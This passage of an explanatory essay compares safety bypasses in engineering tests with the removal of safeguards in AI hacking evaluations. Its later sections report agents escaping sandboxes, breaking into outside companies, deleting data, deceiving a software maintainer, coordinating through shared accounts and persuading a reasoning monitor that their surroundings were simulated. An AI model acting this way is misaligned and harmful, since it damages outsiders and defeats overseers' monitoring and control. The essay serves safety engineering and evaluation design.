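CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, applied the same idea to its Large Hadron Collider, a ring where two proton beams circulate in opposite directions. A stray beam can melt metal, so protective systems around the ring must each send a signal that allows the beam to continue. Some of these systems would also stop the weak beams operators need to set up the machine, so operators can mask some of these signals, which makes the central interlock system ignore them.

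A mask takes effect only when the beam is weak enough. Kain, Wenninger and Schmidt (2009), in *Safe Machine Parameters*, set out the condition:

*N* × (*E* / 450)^1.7 < 10¹²

Here *N* is the number of protons in the beam and *E* is the energy of each proton in gigaelectronvolts (GeV). Protons enter the ring at 450 GeV, where the limit is one trillion protons. A larger beam could damage copper if all of it hit at once. Doubling the energy cuts the permitted number by a factor of about 3.2. At the design energy of 7,000 GeV, the limit is about 9.4 billion protons, less than a hundredth of the limit at entry.

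The system recalculates the condition at least once a second. If operators add protons or raise the energy past the limit, the system removes the masks and responds to the ignored signals again. *Interlocking strategy* (Wenninger, 2005) called this automatic removal part of the central issue in masking. A forgotten mask therefore can't remain in force when the beam becomes dangerous, whereas a forgotten bypass in a chemical plant stays until somebody finds it.

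CERN added further protections. If any part of the calculation fails, the system treats the beam as too strong and ignores the masks. The accelerator that feeds the ring can't send in a high-intensity beam while masks are in effect. *From SPS to LHC* (Schmidt, Kain and colleagues, 2008) notes that some interlocks can never be masked.

The engineers first called the signal that permits masking the "safe beam flag", but renamed it the "set-up beam flag" to avoid carelessness, since a beam below the limit could still do damage in some circumstances. The instruments that count the protons were also not designed for a safety-critical job. Under the 2009 specification, the masks therefore normally switch off as soon as operators begin to raise the energy, even if the beam is still below the limit.

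GSI, a German accelerator centre, describes the same arrangement for its own rings. Most of the interlocks it considers suitable for masking depend on complex beam measurements, such as those from monitors that detect lost particles.

This approach needs something measurable that rises and falls with the danger, such as speed, beam intensity or energy. For the residue treater, temperature would have worked. A bypass that took effect only within five degrees of the required temperature would have served the operators' purpose and left the protection on when the vessel was cold.

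### How much risk a bypass adds

The following invented figures illustrate how to compare a bypass with normal operation. Suppose a plant needs an interlock to act once in ten years on average, and the interlock fails one time in 100. The plant then averages 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year.

A planned test has a one in 50 chance of creating a situation where the interlock would have to act. If the test requires bypassing the interlock, the chance of an accident is the chance of that situation multiplied by the chance that all the interlock's replacements fail. Dividing the result by 0.001, the yearly chance of an accident in normal operation, gives the number of years of normal operation that carry the same risk as the test.

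| Protection during the test | Chance of an accident | Equivalent in normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock active | 0.0002 | 0.2 years |
| Interlock bypassed, nothing in its place | 0.02 | 20 years |
| An operator who misses one time in ten | 0.002 | 2 years |
| The operator and a temporary trip that also fails one time in ten, independently | 0.0002 | 0.2 years |
| The same pair, if both fail together in 5 per cent of cases | 0.001 | 1 year |

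If nothing replaces the bypassed interlock, a single test carries 20 years' worth of risk. An operator reduces that risk by 90%. Adding the temporary trip returns it to the level it would have with the original interlock, but only if the trip's failures are independent of the operator's.

The trip adds much less protection if it tends to fail when the operator does. If the trip and the operator fail independently, the trip fails in one in ten of the cases the operator misses. If both fail together in 5 per cent of all cases, the trip fails in half of the cases the operator misses. This could happen if both rely on the same gauge. If the trip failed every time the operator did, the risk would be two years' worth, the same as with no trip. Planners should ask what could defeat both measures before they add a third.

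Planners commonly assume that the operator will fail one time in ten, and they should be slow to assume a lower rate. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* puts alarms that reduce risk by a factor of up to ten in a lower class. If a company claims a larger reduction, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses have to meet the standard for automatic safety systems. The factor of ten is a boundary between classes, not a measured error rate, but it discourages planners from writing "one in 100" just to make the calculation work.

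The same figures show why the bypass needs a time limit. If the staff forget to restore the interlock after the test, the plant averages 0.1 accidents a year instead of 0.001, which is 100 times the normal risk. After 73 days, the forgotten bypass has added as much risk as running the test with no protection would have.

Risk also adds up when a test is repeated. Managers might accept a year's worth of normal risk for one important test. If they approve the same test every month, they add 12 years' worth of normal risk to each year of operation, even though each approval looks reasonable on its own.

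The least certain number is the 1-in-50 chance that something goes wrong. A plant may have records of how often this happens in a routine check, but the planners of an experiment under new conditions are guessing. If their guess is ten times too low, every result in the table is also ten times too low. The comparison between arrangements is more reliable because every row uses the same guess.

### Which safeguards an AI test needs to remove

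Measuring what a model can do justifies removing only the safeguards that alter the result. The table applies this rule to the common safeguards in an evaluation of hacking ability.

| Safeguard | Does it alter the measured ability? | Suitable setting |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes, if the model declines tasks it could do | Weakened |
| Classifier that blocks requests or answers | Yes | Recording but not blocking |
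| Instructions to stay within the task | Perhaps not, if they allow the attack the task requires | On, unless a trial shows a lower score |
| Review of actions before they happen | Yes, if it blocks steps that the task requires | Blocking only actions outside the task |
| Monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Not unless it leads someone to stop the run | On |
| Network isolation | Not if the task can be done inside the sandbox | On |

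OpenAI ran the models in its July evaluation without the classifiers, standing instructions or action reviews it uses in its products. OpenAI's argument about measuring the models' full ability justifies removing the classifiers, but it doesn't obviously justify removing instructions to leave other companies' computers alone, since a model can follow these and still break into the program it has been asked to attack. OpenAI could test whether the instructions affect the scores by running part of the evaluation with and without them.

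Monitoring of the models' reasoning was limited for a different reason. OpenAI had focused it on employees' use of its models for coding, and much less on research work such as evaluations. Closing this gap would have taken effort and computing power, but would not have reduced accuracy.

However, a model that knows or suspects that someone is watching may behave differently, as the July agents' long effort to get round an imagined check suggests. This is a serious problem for a test of what a model tends to do, because the model may behave well only while it expects bad behaviour to be caught. It matters less for a test of ability, as long as the model still tries to solve the task.

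### OpenAI's estimates of the missing safeguards

OpenAI has estimated what several of these safeguards would have done in July. It made all of the estimates after the event, when it knew what to look for, and it describes those for the instructions and the action review as preliminary.

**Standing instructions.** OpenAI's coding product, Codex, gives models instructions that encourage them to stay within bounds. After the incident, the company built a test of how often models attack computers outside the ExploitGym task. With Codex's instructions and surrounding software, the rate of these attacks could fall to less than 1 per cent of the rate under the simpler instructions used in research.

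That is a large effect, but OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The company also writes that the tendency "can drop" this far, which may describe the best result rather than the average. And a hundredfold reduction for each agent does not make a break-in a hundred times less likely. It would have left about seven of the roughly 700 agents in the attack, and a single agent found and shared the Hugging Face credentials that others then used. Seven agents would have had far fewer discoveries to share, so the attack might well have failed, but we can't tell from this estimate.

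**Action review.** Codex also has a mode in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before they happen, and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In each record OpenAI tested, it found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

Such a reviewer gives more protection if a flag ends the run than if it only blocks the action. An agent that is only blocked can try other actions, and may eventually find one that the reviewer misses. If a flag ends the run, the agent has to get every dangerous action past the reviewer on the first try. If an attack needs five dangerous actions and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of such actions, the chance that all five get through is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, assuming the reviewer's misses are independent. But a hacking test consists largely of actions that look dangerous, so a reviewer that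 can't tell the assigned target from other computers would end every run.

OpenAI says the classifiers that filter its public products would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is the least informative of the estimates, because ExploitGym tests the kind of work these classifiers are meant to block. They might have prevented the break-in, but largely by blocking the evaluation itself.

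**Reasoning monitor.** OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning after the incident. It says the current monitor would have detected the first relevant activity and called its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the monitor was improved after that attack, and a new attack may look different.

A call to the security team would not have been enough by itself either, since staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. The estimate therefore shows that people could have known in time, but not that they would have acted.

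We can't multiply OpenAI's figures to estimate the safeguards' combined effect, because the safeguards may fail in the same cases, as with the operator and the temporary trip. A reasoning monitor and an action reviewer are both AI models judging another model's work, and a misleading explanation from the agent could deceive both. A network sensor that records connections to unapproved addresses would not depend on the agent's explanation.

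### What stood in for the classifiers

OpenAI writes that it needs strong sandboxing to do research safely, because research work often lacks the safeguards in its products. In engineering terms, the sandbox was the compensating measure for the missing classifiers. Under the IEC standard's rule for bypasses, the classifiers could have stayed off only if the sandbox was good enough.

This compensating measure failed when agents took control of the package server, while the classifiers were still off. OpenAI describes the repairs but doesn't describe any decision about whether to continue the evaluation without classifiers. A bypass record linking the measure to the disabled classifiers would have prompted that question, because the condition for leaving them off no longer held.

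OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security purpose, arguing that agents would have to defeat all of them simultaneously. The controls should be independent, but agents don't have to defeat them all at once. The agents had weeks and shared what they learned, so they could defeat one control and then another days later, unless the first breach led someone to stop the run.

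Evaluators could also copy CERN's masking rule. The software that starts an evaluation could allow the classifiers to be off only while a separate check confirms that agents can't reach the internet or any shared server. If the check failed or stopped reporting, the software would pause the agents. Unlike CERN, which can calculate how dangerous its beam is, evaluators don't know how dangerous a new model is until the test is over. But they can find out which computers the model can reach and use that to decide whether safeguards can be off.

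## Limiting the harm if the run goes wrong

Planners can choose every bypass carefully and still be wrong about what the system will do, so they need to work out beforehand how much damage a failed run could cause, and reduce it. Engineers have four main ways to reduce the damage, in rough order of strength: using less energy or dangerous material, putting more distance between the test and people, allowing fewer people nearby, and building barriers that work whatever the tested system does.

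### Why less energy comes first

Using less energy in a test limits the damage a failure can do, whatever causes it. For example, engineers usually test whether a new vessel will hold 100 times atmospheric pressure by filling it with water instead of air. They learn much the same about the vessel either way, but water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy. If a vessel of one cubic metre bursts at that pressure, compressed air releases about 18 megajoules, some 800 times as much as water.

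Distance comes next because it needs no device to work. The pressure of a blast falls to a given level at a distance of

*d* = *k* × *E*^(1/3)

where *E* is the energy released and *k* depends on the pressure chosen. Cutting the energy to an eighth therefore halves the dangerous distance. Someone who moves twice as far away gets the same benefit from the blast, though fragments may fly further. But distance protects only people who stay back.

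Having fewer people at a test reduces the likely casualties but doesn't make the test safer for those who remain. If two people attend instead of 20, the expected number of deaths falls to a tenth.

Barriers come last because they can have gaps or turn out to be too weak. They also have to be independent of the system under test, as a concrete wall is. An automatic shutoff isn't independent if it runs on the same electronics as the machine it is meant to stop. The order is only a rule of thumb, since a thick wall can protect people better than a few extra metres of distance.

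### A fuelled missile with a crowd around it

On 24 October 1960, Soviet engineers at Baikonur in Kazakhstan were preparing the first test flight of the R-16, an intercontinental missile. Its tanks were already full of propellants that ignite when they touch. An electrical defect had delayed the launch, and crews were making repairs and checks on the pad. The second-stage engine ignited and ruptured the first stage below it, and the missile exploded among the people working there.

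A Soviet commission traced the ignition to technicians resetting a sequencing device while the engine's starting system was live. It also found that the managers were overconfident about the missile's safety and made hasty decisions.

RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* describes a safer observation post 800 metres from the pad, where the commission in charge of the launch had gathered. When someone announced another half-hour delay, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Soviet missile forces, had himself driven to the pad to find out what was going on, and he died there. The chief designer of the control system was supervising checks from a bus parked on the pad.

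Draining the missile before the repair would have removed most of the energy but caused a long delay, and Nedelin was apparently under pressure from Moscow. The missile's chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, survived because he had gone into a shelter to smoke. People in the open had little chance. A survivor quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster* said some ran for a covered area, but the road melted in front of them.

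Nobody knows exactly how many people died. The Soviet government kept the accident secret and announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash. Foreign governments learned of the explosion within weeks, and in 1965 the CIA summarised what it knew (The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion*), but the official Soviet press first reported the accident in 1989 and gave no death toll. The best estimate is 78 deaths, counted by a state commission in 1994. Some accounts give 126 deaths, while others give 74 dead and more than 50 injured. Since 74 and 50 add up to about 126, the higher death toll may include the injured.

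### A test in which nothing was supposed to burn

In July 2007, staff of the aircraft builder Scaled Composites were testing parts of a rocket motor at Mojave, California. They planned to run nitrous oxide through the motor's injector without ignition. The nitrous oxide exploded, killing three employees and injuring three more.

Like the Apollo 1 rehearsal, this test was more dangerous than it looked. Nitrous oxide can break down into nitrogen and oxygen without any fuel, releasing about 1.9 megajoules per kilogram, more than 40 per cent of the energy in a kilogram of TNT. California's workplace safety regulator found that the company had not properly informed and trained its workers about these hazards.

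Some of those present watched from behind a chain-link fence, which doesn't stop fragments. If the company had treated the tank as a possible bomb, it could easily have moved everyone back or behind a solid wall. It might also have used carbon dioxide for some of the work, since carbon dioxide flows much like nitrous oxide but doesn't break down in this way. That would have shown whether the injector worked, though not how nitrous oxide behaves in contact with the tank and valves.

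Scaled Composites never established the exact cause. It later advised, among other things, diluting the vapour in the tank with an inert gas, which reduces the available energy. Keeping the staff farther away would have protected them even though nobody understood the mechanism.

### The same measures in an AI test

An evaluator can reduce the AI equivalent of energy by using a weaker model, fewer agents or a shorter run. But using a weaker model usually defeats the purpose of the test, which is to find out what the strongest model can do. Distance therefore matters more. In a computer network, distance means that the agent has no route to anything outside the test, however long it searches.

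Keeping people away from a hazardous physical test corresponds to limiting what an AI agent could reach if it escaped its sandbox. Using invented data and passwords that work only inside the sandbox helps. A barrier is independent if it runs on machines the agent can't alter and doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. Telling a model that it has no internet access is therefore not an independent barrier.

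Testers in several organisations discovered in 2026 that no distance separated their tests from real systems. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. All the tests ran in environments built by Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several developers. On 5 August, Meta confirmed a similar case and blamed it on a configuration error by Irregular (Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026)). Google confirmed its own case on 18 September, after a newspaper had found out about three break-ins in May (ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026)).

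The *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute ran the exercise in its own environment and deliberately allowed internet access.

| Tests | Internet access | What the agents did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at Irregular | Open by mistake; the models were told there was none | Entered outside systems in seven runs, including one case found later | One model stopped when it realised its target was real; others went on |
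| Meta, at Irregular | Open by mistake | Entered one company's systems and reportedly changed them | Not disclosed |
| Google, at Irregular | Open by mistake | Entered the systems of three companies | The model stopped each time, according to Google |
| AISI, in its own environment | Open on purpose | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs | The serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm |

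In the worst of Anthropic's cases, one model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records, and another published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything.

In AISI's most serious case, an agent deceived real people while trying to get harmful code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI admits that the safety margin was narrow in several cases and depended on alert people outside the institute who did not know they were part of a test.

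### Why a model that stops itself is not a barrier

Google told the Wall Street Journal that its cases were not misalignment, because the model stopped once it understood what it had done. It also said the cases did not need public disclosure, because nobody was harmed (Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*). It is good that the model stopped, but by then it had entered three companies' systems without permission. And because Google did not disclose the cases publicly, other evaluators missed a warning.

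Anthropic (2026) later replayed its runs from various points to see what else the models might have done. The model that had stopped on its own kept attacking in most of the replays, so the original stop may have been luck.

The same study corrected Anthropic's first explanation, given in July, that its models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as their instructions said. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When it edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Accurate instructions about the boundary are useful, but evaluators can't depend on them.

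A reasoning monitor can have the same weakness. Anthropic tested a new one on the records and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### Rare in one run, likely across many

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the frequency of incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations for each set of models before a release. If the chance of an incident is one in 10,000 per run and a developer needs 5,000 runs, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or 39 per cent. For four developers with 5,000 runs each, it is 86 per cent. The true figures may be lower, because Irregular gives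 only an upper limit on the frequency and the 5,000 is an assumption.

AISI's figures are far higher. In its 122 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 (21 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. AISI counted failed attempts, and errors in its instructions led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its limits, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

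Searching the records afterwards can miss incidents. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs with the help of an AI agent, but missed a group of runs that contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

### What a shared contractor changes

All the cases involved a live connection. In Irregular's environments, no check had revealed that the boundary was open. AISI knew its own boundary was open. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

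Anthropic gives two good reasons to hire a contractor: outside partners offer more varied tests than it could build alone, and they provide an independent assessment. But several developers then depend on the same contractor's work. If four developers had each built their own environment, it would have taken four mistakes to cause what one mistake apparently caused at Irregular. OpenAI has also reported a case at Irregular (ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*), separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

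A shared supplier could spread warnings just as widely. Anthropic's earliest case dates from January and Google's from May, but Irregular told the affected developers only in late July, after Anthropic had started looking. If anyone had read the record of the January case that month, one message to all of Irregular's customers might have prevented the later cases.

Irregular also usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations, which leaves little time to check each environment carefully unless the check is automatic.

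It is still unclear who was supposed to make that check, because neither company has published what they agreed. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding and says that neither side knew about the connection. A person familiar with the matter told Gold that some of these environments are meant to have limited access, and that this one was set up incorrectly. If both companies had signed a one-page list of permitted connections, each could have tested the environment against it. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, which they must meet before the run.

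Irregular's account leaves other gaps. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, in which an invented company shared its name with a real internet address. But Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios. The same fault may have caused all three, but it can't have been confined to one scenario. Irregular also has not said how many incidents there were in total, a point raised in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

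### How to check a boundary before the run

The check starts from a written list of the connections that the agent needs. An engineer then starts a sandbox in exactly the way planned for the run, takes the agent's place and tries to reach things that should be blocked, such as a public website, the developer's internal systems and another agent's sandbox. One target should be an outside computer that the engineer controls, so that the engineer can check its log for data that got out even when no reply came back.

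The engineer should also run the check on a sandbox that has deliberately been left open. If the check reports that this sandbox is closed, the check is broken. Engineers test level alarms with real liquid for the same reason.

The automatic check suggested earlier as a condition for running without classifiers should cover every sandbox at the start of every run, because testing only a sample can miss faults. If 2 per cent of sandboxes start with an open connection because of an outdated setting, an engineer who tests 20 at random has a 67 per cent chance (0.98^20) of finding nothing wrong.

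Invented names need checking too. Irregular normally looks up a fictional company's name before using it, but missed a little-known address in this case. It now wants to repeat the search before each run, because people register new addresses all the time. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using addresses with endings such as ".test", which the internet's naming rules reserve so that nobody can register an address with them. But a model may recognise the ending and conclude that the target is fake.

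A closed boundary may still be too weak to contain the model being tested. In March AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes (AISI). Before a longer run, evaluators could give a new model tests like these inside a second sandbox that has no outside connection.

Such checks only find departures from the plan. In early July, AISI described an exercise that used AI models to search its research platform for configuration errors. A search for errors would not be expected to flag internet access that the institute had switched on deliberately, and the incident happened later that month.

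### Shared services are part of the boundary

A sandbox can pass every direct test and still leak through a service it is allowed to use, as OpenAI's did through the package server. Testers can find such links by drawing every machine as a point and every permitted connection as an arrow, then following the arrows outwards from the sandbox. Everything along these paths is part of the boundary and needs the same checks. The diagram should also include connections between sandboxes. If 1,000 agents can read and write files on one server, 499,500 pairs of agents can exchange messages, even though no sandbox connects directly to another.

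Evaluators can remove most of these links by giving each run its own read-only copy of the software it needs and deleting that copy afterwards. This takes more storage and preparation than one shared server, but what an agent learns in one run can't help an agent in the next.

The drawing also shows whom each barrier protects. AISI's sandbox kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, and Anthropic's evaluations ran on equipment separate from its customers' data. Both organisations protected themselves from the agents better than they protected everyone else. Irregular notes that few tools protect outsiders from an organisation's own AI agents.

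### What an isolated test may miss

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic. AISI gave its agents access for a similar reason and to let them download tools. The argument has some force, since an agent that can't look up a manual may fail a task it could easily do outside the test.

But it doesn't explain Anthropic's cases, since Anthropic had intended those tests to run without the internet, and the open connection added risk that the measurement didn't require. Evaluators can also get many of the benefits of internet access without an open connection, by copying manuals and tools into the sandbox beforehand or allowing downloads from a few approved places. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. Contact with real people and companies is much harder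 to imitate, and it is also where the harm would occur.

Whether the extra realism is worth the risk depends on the decision the test will inform. Suppose a developer will add stronger safeguards if a model solves at least 60 of 100 tasks, and experts think internet access could help with at most ten of them. If the model solves 65 in isolation, the developer will add the safeguards without a live test. If it solves 40, internet access could raise the score only to 50, which is still below the threshold. A live test could change the decision only if the isolated score is between 50 and 59. This reasoning relies on the estimate of ten, which could be too low because an agent might find help online for tasks that seem self-contained. The developer could check the estimate by testing an older, less dangerous model with and without internet access.

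Isolation is a bigger problem in tests of how a model tends to behave. Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of the trials, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can tell from these trials how often they would take such actions on the real internet.

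Even so, the simulation revealed a dangerous tendency without involving any outsiders. AISI did the same in September, when it found in simulations that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models. Evaluators can start with tests like these and open an outside connection only for a question they can't answer in isolation. That connection should reach only named destinations and pass through a filter on a machine that the agent can't change.

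## Who supervises the run and who can stop it

Walls and closed networks limit the damage from a failed run even when nobody is paying attention, but they cannot correct a test that has drifted from its plan. The turbine test at Chernobyl drifted for most of a day before the reactor exploded. Someone would have had to notice the drift, understand it and have the authority to end the test.

### How nuclear plants supervise an unusual test

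The American nuclear industry has special measures for "infrequently performed tests or evolutions". An evolution is a planned series of operations that changes the state of the plant, such as a start-up. *Problems with “Infrequently Performed Tests” at Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that these measures exist because workers who haven't done a task for months, unlike those who do it every week, may have forgotten steps or may not know that the steps have changed.

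The Salem plant in New Jersey treats a job as special if it is either complex or infrequent, according to Salem Study System's *Evaluation of Special Tests or Evolutions*, a set of draft notes for an operator exam. Under that definition, OpenAI could not have exempted its July evaluation by calling it routine, because a frequent test can still be complex.

Salem Study System's *Special Test or Evolution Screening* divides authority over the test. A senior line manager makes sure that staff screen their activities and appoints a coordinator, who determines whether the test needs special management controls. The managers of the operating shift, who are responsible for the reactor at the time, approve the start. A 2020 exam question about who gives this approval includes the senior line manager as a wrong answer, and the notes warn candidates not to choose it.

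This division separates the person who wants the test result from the person responsible for the reactor. A test director has reasons to carry on, because the preparation is done and the next chance may be a year away. A shift manager has to hand over a safe plant whether or not the test succeeds. At Chernobyl, Dyatlov both oversaw the test and outranked the operators, so anyone with doubts had to raise them with him.

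Everyone involved then attends a briefing. The US Department of Energy's *Infrequently Performed Tests or Evolutions* (1993) says the briefing should cover what the test could do to the plant and what the crew will do if problems arise. If the test goes beyond normal procedures, the crew's supervisor should verify that someone has reviewed and approved it. The guidance also recommends that crews consider all their broken equipment together, because several small faults can leave operators unable to handle an upset they could have managed with only one.

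### Briefings and rehearsals that missed the failure

The crew at the Hope Creek reactor in New Jersey had such a briefing in March 2003, but it left out the most important part. The crew needed to shut down the reactor to repair a fault. The usual method was to press two buttons that insert all the control rods quickly. They feared that this would cool the reactor too fast, so they chose to insert the rods one at a time.

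When the power had fallen below 7 per cent, a valve opened unexpectedly and let steam escape. Pumps replaced the lost water with cold water, which raises the power in this type of reactor. The power rose from 6.5 to 13.5 per cent in about 25 seconds. The written procedure called for pressing the two buttons in this situation. The briefing, however, had covered how to carry out the slow shutdown but not what to do if it went wrong. The crew waited for the power to settle and then carried on.

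At Millstone Unit 2 in February 2011, more thorough preparation also failed. The crew practised a turbine valve test several times in a simulator, and each worker with a hands-on task had a colleague checking the steps against the written procedure. When the real test began, a worker turned the three correct switches in the wrong direction. The checkers didn't notice, more errors followed, and the reactor's power rose by nearly 8 per cent before the crew regained control. Lochbaum points out that nobody had made a mistake in the simulator, so the checkers had never had to catch one. He suggests that instructors tell a worker to reach for the wrong switch during rehearsal.

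In May 2011, the crew at the Pilgrim nuclear plant withdrew too many control rods during a start-up, and the reactor's power began to double every 20 seconds. The automatic shutdown was active and inserted the rods within seconds. People can prepare for a test and still lose control of it, so a good briefing and a well-chosen crew are poor reasons for bypassing an automatic shutdown.

Lochbaum wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and chose these cases because the preparation had failed. He believes the practice has reduced errors overall, but concedes that nobody can count the mishaps it has prevented.

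### A handover flight with nobody in charge of the checks

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France so that its crew could check its systems before XL Airways Germany, a charter airline, returned the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand. About an hour later it crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board. France's air accident bureau, the BEA, published its findings in *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), which the Flight Safety Foundation has summarised.

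The two XL Airways pilots had more than 11,000 flying hours each, and the captain also trained and examined other A320 pilots, but neither had trained for check flights. A third pilot, from Air New Zealand, sat between them to follow the list of checks and record the results, but he had never flown a check flight.

Air New Zealand had based its list of checks on a manual that Airbus uses when it hands new aircraft to customers. On those handover flights, at least one pilot must be a qualified test pilot, and a test engineer reminds the crew of the procedure and the expected readings. Air New Zealand copied the checks but not the requirement for a test pilot and a test engineer.

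The crew had no permission to carry out test manoeuvres in ordinary airspace. The captain had asked a controller at Perpignan that morning whether the flight needed special airspace, and the controller suggested it did not. But a regional controller suspected a "disguised test flight" and refused the crew's request to fly a full circle, because their flight plan didn't allow for it. The crew shortened the flight and improvised the rest.

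One of the remaining checks was to slow the aircraft until its automatic protections activated to prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The check was on the agreed list, but the pilots improvised when and where to do it. The Airbus manual set a minimum height of about 10,000 feet. It also required the crew to review the speed limits and to decide beforehand how they would end the check if the protections didn't work.

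During the approach to Perpignan, the captain told the third pilot that they would postpone the check or drop it. After the aircraft came out of cloud, the captain changed his mind and began the check at about 4,000 feet. When he asked what speeds to expect, the third pilot told him just to keep slowing until the protections acted.

The protections could not act because two of the three sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the airflow were stuck at normal readings. Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days before the flight without covering the sensors, and the water that got into those two froze at cruising height. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), written by two BEA investigators, says that the crew were demonstrating the protections rather than checking them, and waited "somewhat passively" for them to trigger. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, 62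 seconds before the recordings end. The automatic trim had already moved the tail surface fully towards nose-up, and the captain could not push the nose down against it.

Starting at 10,000 feet would have given the crew more time. Even in a vertical dive at the last recorded speed of 263 knots, an aircraft would take over 13 seconds to fall the extra 6,000 feet. That might not have been enough, because the pilots never understood why the nose kept rising.

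The captain had the authority to cancel the check and nearly did, but he didn't need anyone else's agreement to reinstate it. A test director enforcing the manual's conditions would have had to refuse to allow the check at 4,000 feet. The regional controller challenged the flight, but he had authority only over the airspace. When he refused part of the plan, the crew were still free to make up another.

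According to AIN's *French Accident Investigators Find Hole in EU Regs* (2009), the EU's operating regulations did not cover flights like this one in early 2009, and the BEA found no document that set limits for them or described the skills their pilots needed. The BEA recommended that operators either obtain an authorisation or make a declaration. A serious incident on a similar flight in England strengthened its case, and two years after the accident the European Aviation Safety Agency issued a safety bulletin on check flights. Sassofia (2023), a training company, describes proposed amendments to the EU's air operations rules that would make the maintenance check flight a separate type of flight with its own requirements.

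### One operator in Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing the car, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake.

Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Uber's own emergency braking was weaker. When the system recognised an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second in case of a false alarm, then braked hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. It did not warn the operator when this delay began.

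The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. The operator therefore had to spot the danger herself, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for five of the last six seconds, during which the car travelled nearly 100 metres.

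The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react to prevent the crash. Volvo ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own braking switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed to less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but independent testers who recreated the crash with a dummy also found the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

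Until about five months before the crash, two people rode in each car, one to watch the road and the other to take notes on the system. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and stopped sending a second person. The operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet. In the crash, the operator also had no colleague beside her who might have seen the hazard first or noticed that she was watching television.

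A camera recorded the operator throughout, but supervisors said they rarely looked at the videos. Uber employed 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe, about 16 operators per supervisor. If all 16 operators worked on the same day, a supervisor could have watched five minutes of video from each shift in 80 minutes. The operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, so even a five-minute sample from that trip would probably have exposed the problem.

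Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car. A new camera alerted the operator and a supervisor whenever the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's braking could stay on. The technical conflict that had led to the original bypass was therefore solvable, and Uber had not needed to rely so heavily on the operator.

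### Why a person watching is a weak substitute

The NTSB found that the employee's distraction led to the crash, but called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching an automatic system closely because it usually works. In the research it reviewed, investigators had found the effect in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are also worse at detecting a failure when failures are rare.

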